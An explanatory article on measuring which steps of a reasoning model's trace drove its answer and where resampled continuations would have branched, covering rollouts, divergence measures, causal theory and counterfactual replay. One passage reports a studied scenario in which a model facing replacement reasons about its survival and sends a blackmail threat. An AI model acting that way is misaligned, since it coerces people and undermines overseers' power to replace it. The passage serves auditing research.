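# What drove a model's answer, and where its reasoning could have gone elsewhere

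## One trace, two questions

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long working text, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. In the trace, the model may restate the problem, try an approach, check a calculation, or drop the approach and start again. People tend to read the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. The trace is also a random sample, so a second run on the same question will usually produce a different trace and may produce a different answer.

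We can ask two questions about such a trace. The attribution question is which steps produced the final answer. The branching question is at which steps another likely continuation would have led to a different answer. The two questions require different measurements, and a step that matters a great deal for one may not matter at all for the other.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described a widely studied model of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The developers gave an early version, R1-Zero, a template for writing its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. Training rewarded correct final answers and adherence to the format, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. It did not reward the model for showing which steps mattered, so an analyst has to find that out by experiment.

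### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning models as consuming their own output tokens, so whatever the model writes in its first line becomes input for everything after it.

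*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user asking who the current British head of state is. The model begins "The current year is", and the next token may be 2021 or 2024. Elizabeth II died in September 2022, so 2021 leads to Queen Elizabeth and 2024 to King Charles. Suppose 2021 has a probability of 25% at this point and 2024 has 75%.

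The temperature setting controls how evenly the draw spreads over the candidates. The software divides each score by the temperature T before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one. The model writes 2021 in 25% of runs at T = 1, about 14% at T = 0.6, and about 32% at T = 1.5. At T = 0 the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, so 2021 never appears.

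Greedy decoding would in principle make the trace repeatable, but it works badly for reasoning models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that at temperature 0 all the reasoning models it tested looped on some competition mathematics problems, repeating the same long run of text at least twenty times. Providers therefore suggest temperatures usually between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). OpenAI's o3-mini did not let users set the temperature at all, according to *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025). In ordinary use, then, a trace is one sample from the many that the model could have produced for the same prompt.

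### Prefixes, rollouts and answer distributions

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that one sampled trace is not enough to support claims about what caused an answer, and that researchers should study the whole distribution of traces a model might write for a prompt. There are far too many possible texts to write that distribution out, but an analyst can fix part of a trace and sample the rest many times.

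The trace under study, together with the answer it ended in, is the observed trace. The analyst divides it into steps, which may be tokens, sentences or chunks of fixed length. Bogdan and colleagues favour sentences, on the grounds that a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several moves of the reasoning. The prompt plus the trace up to some chosen step is a prefix. If the analyst hands the prefix back to the model and lets it write on to a final answer, the result is one rollout. Drawing many rollouts from the same prefix is resampling, and the share of rollouts that end in each answer estimates the answer distribution at that prefix:

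probability of answer *a* given the prefix ≈ rollouts ending in *a* ÷ all rollouts

In the head-of-state example, take the prefix that ends in "The current year is". Suppose that the model goes on to answer Queen Elizabeth in 90% of rollouts once it has written 2021, and in 10% once it has written 2024, since a model can slip in either direction. The answer distribution at the prefix follows:

0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30

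The model answers Queen Elizabeth with a probability of 30% and King Charles with 70%. Adding the single token 2021 to the prefix changes these probabilities to 90% and 10%. A trace that ends in Queen Elizabeth would not show that the model usually answers King Charles from the original prefix.

How far one can trust such numbers depends partly on how the rollouts, which are texts, are sorted into answers. Bigelow and colleagues had a second language model extract the final answer from each. Sorting takes judgement when the outcome is a kind of conduct, such as whether an email amounts to blackmail, and Macar and colleagues also gave that task to a language model.

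The estimate also has sampling error. With 100 rollouts and a true probability of 30%, it will typically be off by four or five percentage points, and with 20 rollouts by about ten. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026, *Forking Fast*), so halving it takes four times as many. A small jump between consecutive steps may therefore be just noise.

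An answer distribution depends on the sampling settings as well as the model and the prompt. Bogdan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, Macar and colleagues at 0.7, and *Forking Fast* used 1.0. In the example, lowering the temperature to 0.6 at the year token alone would reduce the probability of Queen Elizabeth from 30% to about 21%. An auditor who resamples at settings that differ from those in actual use is therefore measuring a somewhat different system.

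### The same token for both questions

Suppose the observed trace reads, "The current year is 2021. The head of state at that date is Queen Elizabeth." Two reasonable questions are what the answer depended on and where the trace could have gone differently. The natural answer to the first is the year. If we change 2021 to 2024 and keep the words "The head of state at that date is", the model will most likely complete them with King Charles. The answer to the second is also the year, because 2024 was a likely token there and most rollouts that contain it end in King Charles.

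They agree because the answer in this trace uses the year, and the model could easily have written a different year. They could disagree if the user's prompt carried a date stamp from 2021. The model would then write 2021 in practically every run. Changing that token might still change the completion, but resampling at that point would produce no other answer. Bogdan and colleagues refer to this possibility when they remark that a computation can be necessary for an answer and yet predetermined by earlier sentences.

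The opposite case is just as easy to construct. Suppose that after the year the model writes "The question is straightforward", but that one time in ten it would have written instead that the user probably means the head of government, and the trace would then have ended with the prime minister's name. If we delete "The question is straightforward" and keep the rest, the answer is still Queen Elizabeth. Nothing later in the trace depends on that sentence, even though a plausible alternative in its place would have led to a different answer.

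Knowing which sentences tend to accompany which answers isn't enough to answer either question. Macar and colleagues mention the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no". A "no" almost always follows it, but the earlier text had already determined that answer. Bigelow and colleagues make a similar point about the final tokens of an answer. These tokens are nearly certain given everything before them, so a model's confidence at the end doesn't show how uncertain the outcome was earlier.

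### Measuring how far the answers move

To compare prefixes, an analyst needs a number for how much their answer distributions differ. A difference in percentages is enough when there are two possible answers, but when there are more, researchers mostly use one of two measures.

Total variation distance takes the gap between the two probabilities for each answer, adds the gaps up and halves the sum. In the notation of *Forking Fast*, for distributions p and q over K answers:

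TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|, with k running from 1 to K

In the example, before the model writes the year, the probability of Queen Elizabeth is 30% and that of King Charles is 70%. After it writes "2021", the probabilities are 90% and 10%. The distance between the two distributions is ½ (|0.90 − 0.30| + |0.10 − 0.70|) = 0.60, which means 60 percentage points of probability have moved from King Charles to Queen Elizabeth. The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common, and swapping the two distributions doesn't change the result.

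Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is less intuitive. Shlens (2014), in *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory*, explains it through a guessing problem in which data come from one distribution, p, and someone tries to account for them with another, q. The divergence measures how badly q does on average.

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ log₂ (pₖ / qₖ)

Let p be the distribution after 2021 and q the distribution before it. Then KL = 0.90 × log₂(0.90/0.30) + 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.70), which is 1.43 − 0.28, or about 1.15 bits. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, uses natural logarithms, which give 0.79 nats for the same divergence. Swapping p and q gives about 1.49 bits. Readers comparing figures from different papers therefore need to know both the unit and the order of the distributions.

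The measures can also rank steps differently. If one step raises an answer from 50% to 55% and another raises an answer from 1% to 6%, the total variation distance is 0.05 in both cases. The KL divergence of the later distribution from the earlier one is about 0.007 bits for the first step and about 0.085 bits for the second, roughly twelve times as much. This sensitivity to rare answers is useful when the rare answer is the dangerous one, but it is a problem when there are few rollouts. If an answer appears in the sample for p but not in the sample for q, the divergence is infinite, and the analyst must adjust the counts by some rule of thumb.

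### On-policy and off-policy text

To compare what happened with what might have happened, an analyst needs alternative text, and its source matters. Macar and colleagues call a change on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from the trace up to that point, and off-policy otherwise. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action. Off-policy text includes sentences written by a researcher, by another model, or by the same model in a different context.

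In the example, 2024 is an on-policy alternative to 2021, while 1750 is off-policy. So is "coconut", Bigelow and colleagues' example of a token that would certainly change what follows but that the model would almost never sample. Only on-policy alternatives count for the branching question, because the aim is to learn where the model itself might plausibly have gone. Bigelow and colleagues therefore consider only alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5%. Some cutoff is necessary, but a higher or lower one would change which alternatives enter the analysis.

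For attribution, the case is less clear. If an analyst types in 1750 and the model then names George II, that is fair evidence that the answer follows the year. But odd text may produce an odd response. The model may treat 1750 as a mistake and correct it, and the analyst might then wrongly conclude that the answer never depended on the year. Holding the later text fixed raises the same problem, because a passage written to follow 2021 may fit badly after 2024, and the combined text would then be one the model would never have produced.

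### Who needs which question

A company might use a reasoning model to screen job applications, a case Macar and colleagues examine with real résumé prompts and a yes-or-no decision on whether to interview. A rejected applicant who asks for an explanation wants attribution, which identifies what in this trace led to the "no". Knowing that 40% of reruns would have ended in "yes" may help the applicant's appeal, but it does not explain the refusal. A regulator checking whether the system treats the same file consistently does need that percentage, and an account of one trace would be of little use.

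An engineer who has to correct a wrong answer probably needs the answers to both questions. If the model often writes something better at the step where the error entered, sampling several continuations there and keeping a good one may be enough. If the model writes the faulty step nearly every time, sampling again from the same place will mostly reproduce it, and the engineer has to change the prompt (by adding a date stamp, in the case of the British monarch) or the model's training.

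These two questions matter more in audits for dangerous behaviour. Macar and colleagues study a scenario in which a model that faces replacement writes about its own survival and then sends a blackmail threat. Whether the sentences about survival caused the threat is a question of attribution, and a reader who trusts the trace will assume that they did. The auditor also has to worry about a trace that ends harmlessly but would have ended in blackmail if the model had written another likely sentence halfway through. Reading that trace more closely will not reveal the danger, because the dangerous text is not in it.

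## How the two questions come apart

In the example of the British monarch, a date stamp in the prompt was enough to separate the two questions at a single token. Separating them across a whole trace requires numbers, and an analyst can assign three to each step: its dependence, realised shift and branching. Realised shift and branching follow simple laws of probability, which limit what an analyst can learn from one trace.

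### Three quantities for one step

Suppose an observed trace has n steps and ends in the answer *a*. Vₖ is the probability that the model ends in *a* given the prompt and the first k steps, so V₀ is the probability given the prompt alone. Each Vₖ can be estimated by resampling.

The realised shift of a step is the change in the answer distribution when the analyst adds the step the model actually wrote. For the observed answer alone, the shift of step t is Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁, which can be negative. For all answers, the analyst can measure the shift with total variation distance or KL divergence.

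Branching concerns all the steps the model could have written at that point. Each step leads to its own answer distribution, and branching is large when the model has a fair chance of writing steps whose distributions differ. Bigelow and colleagues estimate an answer distribution for each position in the text and another for each likely token at that position. They note that a fork may cause no lasting change in the distributions from one position to the next, because the model never wrote the alternative. They therefore use change-point statistics for abrupt changes along the written path and survival analysis for forks toward tokens the model did not write.

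To measure dependence, the analyst hides or alters a step, keeps the rest of the written text as it is, and records how much the later text or the answer changes. Bogdan and colleagues do this by blocking the model's attention to a sentence. The later text has to stay because if the analyst deletes a calculation and lets the model write on from there, the model may redo it.

V also differs from the answer the model would give if interrupted. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, use "verdict" for the probability that the final answer will be correct and "commitment" for the probability that an answer forced at the current point would be correct. In one experiment, they inserted a sentence that claimed an earlier error and offered a wrong answer at 90 points where a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, already had the right answer to a mathematics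 problem. Answers forced immediately afterwards were correct in only 32.2% of cases. When the model continued reasoning instead, its final answer was correct in 93.6% of cases, compared with 94.4% without the insertion.

### The arithmetic of realised shifts

The realised shifts along a trace have a fixed total, because every V except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

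(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀ = 1 − V₀

The last V is 1 because the complete trace states *a*, so the shifts of all the steps add up to 1 − V₀. If the model gives *a* in 99% of runs from the prompt, that total is just 0.01, even if the answer depends heavily on a calculation halfway through. The total includes negative shifts, so if V falls by 0.30 at one step and recovers later, the positive shifts alone add up to more than 1 − V₀.

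Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, study V for the correct answer, which they call "potential". They concentrate on competition problems that a model solves only some of the time, because the potential gives no information about the steps if the model always succeeds. They also warn that a stretch where the potential stays flat may contain necessary work that the model does reliably, such as a long multiplication.

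Before the model writes a step, the expected shift is zero. Let P(s) be the probability of a possible next step s, and V(s) the probability of *a* once the model has written s. Every rollout from the prefix begins with one of these steps, so the current V is already their weighted average:

V = Σ P(s) V(s), and therefore Σ P(s) [V(s) − V] = 0

Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a martingale. Zhou and colleagues prove the result for the probability of a correct final answer, and the proof works for any answer fixed in advance. Forced answers lack this property and may get better or worse on average as the reasoning continues. The result also requires the same sampling settings for the trace and the rollouts, so an analyst who resamples at a different temperature may find an average shift caused only by the mismatch.

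A predictable step therefore cannot raise V by much. If the model writes a step with probability p, its gain times p must equal the average loss on the alternatives times 1 − p. That loss cannot exceed V, so the gain is at most V(1 − p)/p. A step that the model writes 95% of the time can raise V by at most about 0.05, however important the step is to the argument.

However, the observed answer is whichever one the trace happened to reach, not one fixed in advance. Among runs that end in *a*, steps that favour *a* are over-represented. In those runs step s has probability P(s)V(s)/V, and the expected shift equals the variance of V(s) divided by V, which is never negative. Bachmann and colleagues prove the corresponding result for correct answers and connect it with the intuition that a reasoning trace accumulates evidence. But the result would also hold for a model that tossed a coin and wrote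 down the outcome, so a rising average among successful traces is not evidence of good reasoning.

A single trace doesn't have to rise steadily either. Bachmann and colleagues tested six models on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Between 15% and 45% of correct traces met their criterion for a steady rise, depending on the model. Their theorem concerns an average over traces, so it allows any single trace to fall, although they describe the erratic curves as going against it.

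### Average branching as information

A measure of branching has to include the steps the model did not write. One possible measure is the mutual information between the next step S and the final answer A, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Their possible values are written s and y, and all probabilities are conditional on the prefix.

I(S; A) = Σ P(s, y) log₂ [ P(s, y) / (P(s) P(y)) ]

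Since P(s, y) = P(s) P(y | s), the P(s) inside the logarithm cancels. Grouping the terms by step gives:

I(S; A) = Σ P(s) · KL( P(A | s) ‖ P(A) )

To calculate the average branching at a step, we take the KL divergence between the answer distribution after each step the model might write and the one before it, then average these divergences, weighted by the steps' probabilities. The realised divergence is the same KL divergence for the step in the observed trace. The model drew that step from P(s), so the realised divergence is a single draw from a distribution whose mean is the average branching. It is a poor guide to that mean when most of the values are tiny and a rare one is large.

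Mutual information is symmetric, so we can also express it as the reduction in uncertainty about the step once we know the answer:

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A) ≤ H(S)

H is entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probabilities. A choice between two equally likely steps has an entropy of one bit, and the entropy is zero when the model always writes the same step. Because entropy cannot be negative, average branching cannot exceed the entropy of the next step. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive this bound in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* for single tokens and a reward for the final answer, averaging over outcomes instead of steps. They stress that high entropy is necessary but not sufficient for a token to carry much information about the outcome.

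The term "forking tokens" can be confusing because it has two definitions. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) uses it for tokens with high entropy, whereas Bigelow and colleagues use it for tokens whose replacement changes the outcome. A high-entropy token may not change the outcome, since the model may be very unsure which of several phrases to use when all of them lead to the same answer.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) examines a trace by OLMo-3.1-32B-Think on a problem from AIME 2025. The researchers sampled 16 completions at each of 128 line breaks to estimate V for the correct answer, then compared two rules for choosing ten places to branch. The first rule chose places by entropy. Six of its ten choices lay in a stretch where V was already 1, and the inequality allows this kind of waste. For the second rule, the researchers asked the model for its answer at successive points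 and chose the places where its reply changed most. These places captured 3.6 times as much movement in V as those chosen by entropy. This is only one trace, and 16 completions give only a coarse estimate of V.

### A trace in five steps

Suppose a model gives the observed answer to a problem in half of all runs and one other answer in the rest. At step 1, it chooses between two equally likely methods, which lead to the observed answer with probabilities 0.90 and 0.10. In the observed trace, it chooses the first method. Step 2 is a calculation that the model would always write after choosing that method.

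At step 3 the model continues with probability 0.95 and doubts its result with probability 0.05. V is 0.94 if it continues and 0.14 if it doubts. In the observed trace it continues. Step 4 is a remark that changes nothing, and step 5 states the answer.

| Step | V before and after | Realised shift | Average branching | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chooses a method | 0.50 → 0.90 | +0.40 | 0.53 bits | A turn taken |
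| 2. Calculates | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0 | 0 | A step used but predetermined |
| 3. Continues | 0.90 → 0.94 | +0.04 | 0.13 bits | A branch not taken |
| 4. Makes a remark | 0.94 → 0.94 | 0 | 0 | An idle step |
| 5. States the answer | 0.94 → 1.00 | +0.06 | 0.33 bits | The answer itself |

The shifts add up to 0.50, which is 1 − V₀. At each step, the possible shifts average to zero when weighted by their probabilities. At step 1, the shift was equally likely to be +0.40 or −0.40. At step 3, it had a 95% chance of being +0.04 and a 5% chance of being −0.76, which cancel out because 0.95 × 0.04 and 0.05 × 0.76 both equal 0.038.

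Step 1 is a turn taken. It has the largest shift and the most branching, so an analyst looking for either will find it. Either method would have moved the answer distribution by 0.53 bits, so the realised divergence happens to equal the average. Dependence is still a separate question, because hiding the sentence that announced the method may change very little once the calculation is written and already follows that method.

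The model's answer depends on the calculation in step 2, but the calculation is predetermined. The model would write it in every run that reached this point, so its shift and branching are zero. If the analyst hides the calculation, leaves steps 3 and 4 in place and lets the model state its answer, V falls from 0.94 to 0.20, which gives a dependence of 0.74. Deleting the calculation and resampling from the same place would leave V at 0.90, because the model would write it again.

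*Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025), which uses entropy to compress reasoning traces, proves in a lemma that the information a step carries about the answer, given all the other steps, cannot exceed the entropy of that step given the earlier ones. For step 2 that limit is zero. But the lemma applies to texts the model writes on its own, and all of those that use this method include the calculation. It doesn't establish what the model would answer if someone removed the calculation, so low entropy is not enough to show that a step can be removed.

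At step 3, the model could have expressed doubt but did not. The realised divergence is 0.015 bits, while the average branching is 0.129 bits, almost nine times as much. Nearly 90% of that average comes from the branch where the model expresses doubt.

To estimate V on the missing branch, the analyst has to put the alternative into the prefix and sample from there. In principle, V could be inferred from the observed branch, because the shifts must average to zero, so a gain of 0.04 with a probability of 0.95 implies an average loss of 0.76 on everything else. But sampling error makes this inference useless in practice. With 100 rollouts before the step and 100 after it, the estimate of V on the missing branch would have a standard error of about 0.75, and V only ranges from 0 to 1.

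The two candidates differ by 0.80 in V at both step 1 and step 3. Average branching is four times as large at step 1 because the rejected method was ten times as likely as the doubt. Weighting by likelihood makes sense for someone who wants to know where most of the variation between runs arises. An auditor worried about a rare but harmful outcome may do better to look at the worst plausible alternative.

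Hiding the remark in step 4 changes nothing, but its entropy could still be high. If the model had eight equally likely ways of phrasing it, the entropy would be three bits and the average branching would still be zero.

Step 5 has more branching than step 3 because the model states its answer there, which removes any remaining uncertainty. The only alternative at step 5 is the other answer, which has a probability of 0.06, so we learn little from this branching about where the reasoning could have gone. The total branching across steps, averaged over all the traces the model might write, equals the entropy of the answer at the start, which is one bit here. In this trace, the total is 0.99 bits.

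### Backup causes

By a common test for causes, a step in a trace caused the answer if the model would have given a different answer without that step. The test gives the wrong result when the model could have reached the same answer another way.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) cites the standard example, in which Jim is stabbed and poisoned, and dies. If the stabbing killed him before the poison could work, it caused his death, even though he would have died without it. Philosophers call this preemption. Either the stabbing or the poison would have been enough to kill him, but only one did, and something prevented the other from working. The paper credits the analysis to the philosopher David Lewis (1973) and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern.

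Preemption can occur at many points in a reasoning trace. Suppose a model recalls a formula and uses it to calculate the answer. It recalls the formula in 90% of runs and derives it from scratch in the other 10%, and V is 0.95 either way. The recalled formula has a realised shift of zero and no branching, although it is not predetermined. If an analyst bans the recalled formula and resamples, the model derives the formula instead and V stays at 0.95, even though the answer in the observed trace came from the recalled formula.

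Lewis's remedy was to look for a chain of events between cause and outcome in which each event depends on the one before. The calculation would not have taken the form it did without the recalled formula, and the answer depended on the calculation. This works if the model can no longer use the backup once the calculation has begun. But a reasoning model can fall back on another way of reaching the answer even after it has finished a calculation, and then the answer doesn't depend on the calculation either.

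Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, take a different approach. They describe a situation with structural equations, which specify how the value of each variable follows from the values of others, and define an actual cause within that description. Halpern later modified the definition. Roughly, in the modified version, C is an actual cause of E under three conditions:

- C and E both occurred.
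- There is some set of other facts such that, if we hold them as they actually were, a change to C would have prevented E.
- No smaller part of C would do.

If we hold fixed that the poison did not act, Jim would have lived without the stabbing, so the stabbing counts as a cause. We can likewise hold fixed that the model did not write the derivation in the trace. If we then hide the recalled formula, the remaining text may no longer lead to the answer. Measuring dependence does something close to this, so it can detect a step that resampling misses because the step has a backup. However, the resulting text may be off-policy.

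If a trace contains two complete derivations of the same result, hiding either one leaves the answer unchanged, even when the rest of the text is held fixed. This is called overdetermination. Under Halpern's modified definition, the two derivations together are the cause and each is part of it, so an experiment has to hide both to detect their effect.

The test also doesn't specify what "without" means. At step 3 of the example, deleting the sentence in which the model continues might change nothing, while replacing it with the doubt would reduce V from 0.94 to 0.14. If we count the replacement, an almost empty sentence becomes a cause of the answer because something harmful could have replaced it. A deleted idea may also return later in other words. Macar and colleagues call this tendency resilience and measure it by repeated resampling.

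These definitions are not settled. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) says that the exact meanings of preemption and overdetermination remain elusive, and argues that the two main theories in the Halpern-Pearl tradition violate a reasonable constraint. According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework*, Beckers extended the definitions to nondeterministic models only in 2025. Language models draw their tokens at random, so the older deterministic definitions fit them only if the analyst treats the random draws as part of the situation. It is therefore useful for experimenters to state which facts a test holds fixed.

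### Replaying the same run

If the model had expressed doubt at step 3 of the example, it would still have reached the observed answer 14% of the time. This is a rate across runs like the observed one, so we can't use it to determine whether this particular run would have reached the same answer if doubt had replaced step 3 and everything else had stayed the same.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) explains the difference using Judea Pearl's hierarchy. Association concerns patterns in what we observe. Intervention concerns what happens, in general, when we change something. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. Fresh rollouts from an altered prefix are interventions because each uses new random numbers, whereas a counterfactual about one run has to keep that run's random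 numbers.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a model that says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If we change blue to purple and sample the rest with new random draws, the model might thank the user for asking and ask for their favourite colour. If we reuse the original draws, it might say that purple is the colour of lavender, and the rest of the reply would keep a similar structure.

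To reuse the draws, we need a description of the sampler that separates the model's probabilities from the randomness, such as the Gumbel-max method. For each token in the vocabulary, the software takes the logarithm of the token's probability and adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution. It then writes the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability that the model gave it. Once we know the random numbers, the probabilities determine which token is written.

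Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 at some position and token B has 0.4, and their random numbers are 0.30 and 0.50. Adding each random number to the natural log of the token's probability gives −0.51 + 0.30 = −0.21 for A and −0.92 + 0.50 = −0.42 for B, so the software writes A. If changing an earlier step shifts the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the software still writes A with the same random numbers. If the change shifts them to 0.4 and 0.6, the totals are −0.62 and −0.01, and the software writes B.

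A change in the probabilities does not always change the token. Among runs where A was chosen at a probability of 0.6, replay would keep A in two thirds of cases after its probability fell to 0.4, whereas a fresh draw would produce A in only 40%. The underlying property is that the original token can be replaced by another only if the other token's probability has risen relative to its own, which Chatzi and colleagues call counterfactual stability.

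Chatzi and colleagues implemented replay by storing the state of the random number generator at each position. They generated answers to 2,000 prompts with each of two language models and made two separate one-token changes to every answer. Replayed continuations resembled the originals more closely than fresh ones did. In one story, they changed only a sea captain's name, from Lyra to Maeve. The fresh continuation of the altered first sentence departed from the original after a few words, while the replayed one matched it for one full sentence and the opening words of the next. The name looked irrelevant to the plot, but changing it changed this run's ending from loss to Maeve's reunion with her lost love.

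Outsiders rarely have the random numbers used to generate a text. Ravfogel and colleagues show how to draw random numbers that are consistent with the text. At each position, the written token must have had the highest total of model score and random number, so their procedure draws a total for that token and then lower totals for the others. Repeating this gives a range of possible counterfactual texts instead of one.

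They used the procedure to study changes to a model itself, including an edit to GPT2-XL meant to make it place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. When they replayed 75 sentences that had placed the museum in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactuals mentioned Rome and the rest still mentioned Paris. Unrelated parts of the sentences also changed. The same approach could apply to a changed reasoning step, and Chatzi and colleagues suggest using replay to measure how much different parts of an output matter to its conclusion.

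Replay has a deeper limitation, because different samplers can produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One common sampler lays them end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks a random point. A point at 0.75 falls in B's section. If A then drops to 0.2 while B and C rise in proportion, to 0.48 and 0.32, the same point falls in C's section, even though C has not become more likely relative to B. A sampler using the Gumbel-max method that had first picked B would still pick B. Resampling cannot show which counterfactual is right, because both samplers give every token the same probability.

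Stability is a choice, and Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge Haugh and Singal's argument that whether it is suitable depends on the application. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that token-level counterfactuals of this kind always raise the probability of the token the model originally wrote. Replay may therefore make a run look more robust than it would under another sampler. Replacing a whole sentence also creates a practical difficulty. The stored random numbers belong to token positions, so if the new sentence is longer than the old one, the later numbers are applied to different parts of the text.

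A developer who sampled with the Gumbel-max method and saved the random numbers can work out how this particular run would have ended. Anyone else has to assume a sampler to do so. The 14% from fresh rollouts depends only on the model's probabilities, so it doesn't require that assumption.

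## Finding where the trace could have gone elsewhere

A search for branch points needs only fresh rollouts, not the random numbers required to replay a run, so anyone who can make a model continue a partly written text can do one. The analyst chooses which outcome to count, divides the trace into steps, lists the plausible alternatives at each step, samples rollouts from each alternative and compares the answer distributions. The early choices matter because the results cannot include an alternative that the analyst never listed.

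### The procedure in order

Defining the outcome comes first because its categories determine what counts as a different answer. For multiple-choice questions, Bigelow and colleagues used the answer letters. For free-text questions, they kept the six most probable answers and put everything else under "Other", including replies they could not parse. Even so, for one question they counted nearly identical answers as separate outcomes because the wording differed. A step that only changes the wording of a name would then look like a branch point.

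Rollouts that never reach an answer need their own category. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues cut off a reasoning model's rollouts after 1,536 tokens, and in one of their examples the fork is where the rollouts stop producing an answer. An analyst who discarded unfinished rollouts would miss this fork.

The analyst next chooses whether to look for alternatives to tokens or to sentences. With tokens, the model supplies an exact probability for every candidate, so the analyst can list the alternatives without sampling. A model could write too many different sentences to list, so the analyst has to sample some, group those with the same meaning and estimate each group's probability from its frequency. A group with a probability of 5% will appear at least once among 30 samples about 79% of the time, and among 100 samples about 99% of the time. Working with sentences still takes much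 less compute, though, and the counterfactual importance measure of Bogdan and colleagues applies to sentences.

After listing the alternatives, the analyst appends each one to the prefix and samples the same number of rollouts from each. Sampling only from the shared prefix would be wasteful, since an alternative with a 5% probability would begin only one or two rollouts in 30.

The last step is the comparison, between successive prefixes for the realised shifts and between candidates at the same position for the branching.

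### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow and colleagues turned this procedure into a method called Forking Paths Analysis, presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The observed trace is a single response that the model writes by greedy decoding. At every token, the analyst takes up to ten candidates with a probability of at least 5%, appends each one to the prefix and samples 30 rollouts.

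Let o(t, w) be the answer distribution after candidate w at position t, and p(w) the probability of that candidate. The distribution at the position is again the weighted average:

o(t) = Σ p(w) · o(t, w)

The method generates about one million tokens for each trace, which cost about $2 with GPT-3.5. For example, a 200-token trace with an average of 1.5 candidates per position, 30 rollouts per candidate and 100 tokens per rollout needs 200 × 1.5 × 30 × 100 = 900,000 tokens. A longer trace has more positions and longer rollouts, so the cost grows with the square of the length. With the same number of candidates per position and rollouts per candidate, a 10,000-token reasoning trace would need 2.25 billion tokens.

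According to the paper, each rollout is weighted in proportion to the probability of its text, which is questionable because the model already writes probable texts more often, so their probability is counted twice. For example, if a model writes one continuation 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, plain counting gives 60% and 40%, but the weighted estimate is 69% and 31%. In long texts, one rollout can be a thousand times as probable as another, so a few of the 30 rollouts may determine the whole estimate. If the experiments used the weights as described, their answer distributions are noisier than you would expect from 30 rollouts.

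### Change points along the written text

The first of the method's two tests looks for abrupt changes in o(t). Bigelow and colleagues reduce the distribution at each position to a single number, its L2 distance from the distribution at the start (the square root of the summed squared differences). A statistical model then divides this series into stretches, fits a straight line to each and estimates how probable a break is at each token. They accept that a trace has a change point when the evidence for at least one break is more than nine times as strong as the evidence for none.

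Reducing each distribution to its distance from the starting one loses information. Suppose a model starts by giving three answers equal probability, then puts all the probability on A, and later moves it all to B. Both later distributions are 0.82 from the first, so the series of distances stays flat when the model switches from A to B.

The statistical model also tended to find false change points in traces where very little happened. To counter this, Bigelow and colleagues tuned its noise setting and added random noise to the series. The added noise had a variance of 0.03, or a standard deviation of about 0.17, which is large enough to hide modest changes.

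A change point marks a large realised shift, where the written text moved the answer distribution, and it is also evidence of a branch point. A token with probability p cannot move the distribution by more than 1 − p in total variation distance, by the same averaging that limits predictable steps. If one token moves the distribution by 0.30, the model must have had at least a 30% chance of writing something else, and those alternatives must on average lead to different answers.

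### Survival of the alternatives never written

Change points can miss alternatives that the model never wrote. To account for these, Bigelow and colleagues use survival analysis, a statistical method for studying the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown. Here the event is choosing a token whose answer distribution differs from the written token's by more than some threshold. The hazard h(t) is the total probability of all such tokens at position t. Survival S(t) is the probability of never choosing one when a new token is drawn at each position up to t, with the written text restored after each draw.

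The formula in the paper is

S(t) = 1 − h(1) × h(2) × … × h(t)

and the conference version prints it in the same way. This looks like a slip. The product of the hazards is the probability of a failure at every single position, so one minus the product is the probability of escaping at least once. It would rise as the text grew longer, and a single position with no hazard would set it to 1 for the rest of the trace. The standard formula multiplies the chances of getting past each position:

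S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

With a hazard of 1% at each of 150 tokens, the standard formula gives 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 0.22, while the printed one gives almost exactly 1. The paper's survival curves fall along the text and mostly end at low values, as they would under the standard formula, so the error is probably in the printed formula and not in the calculations.

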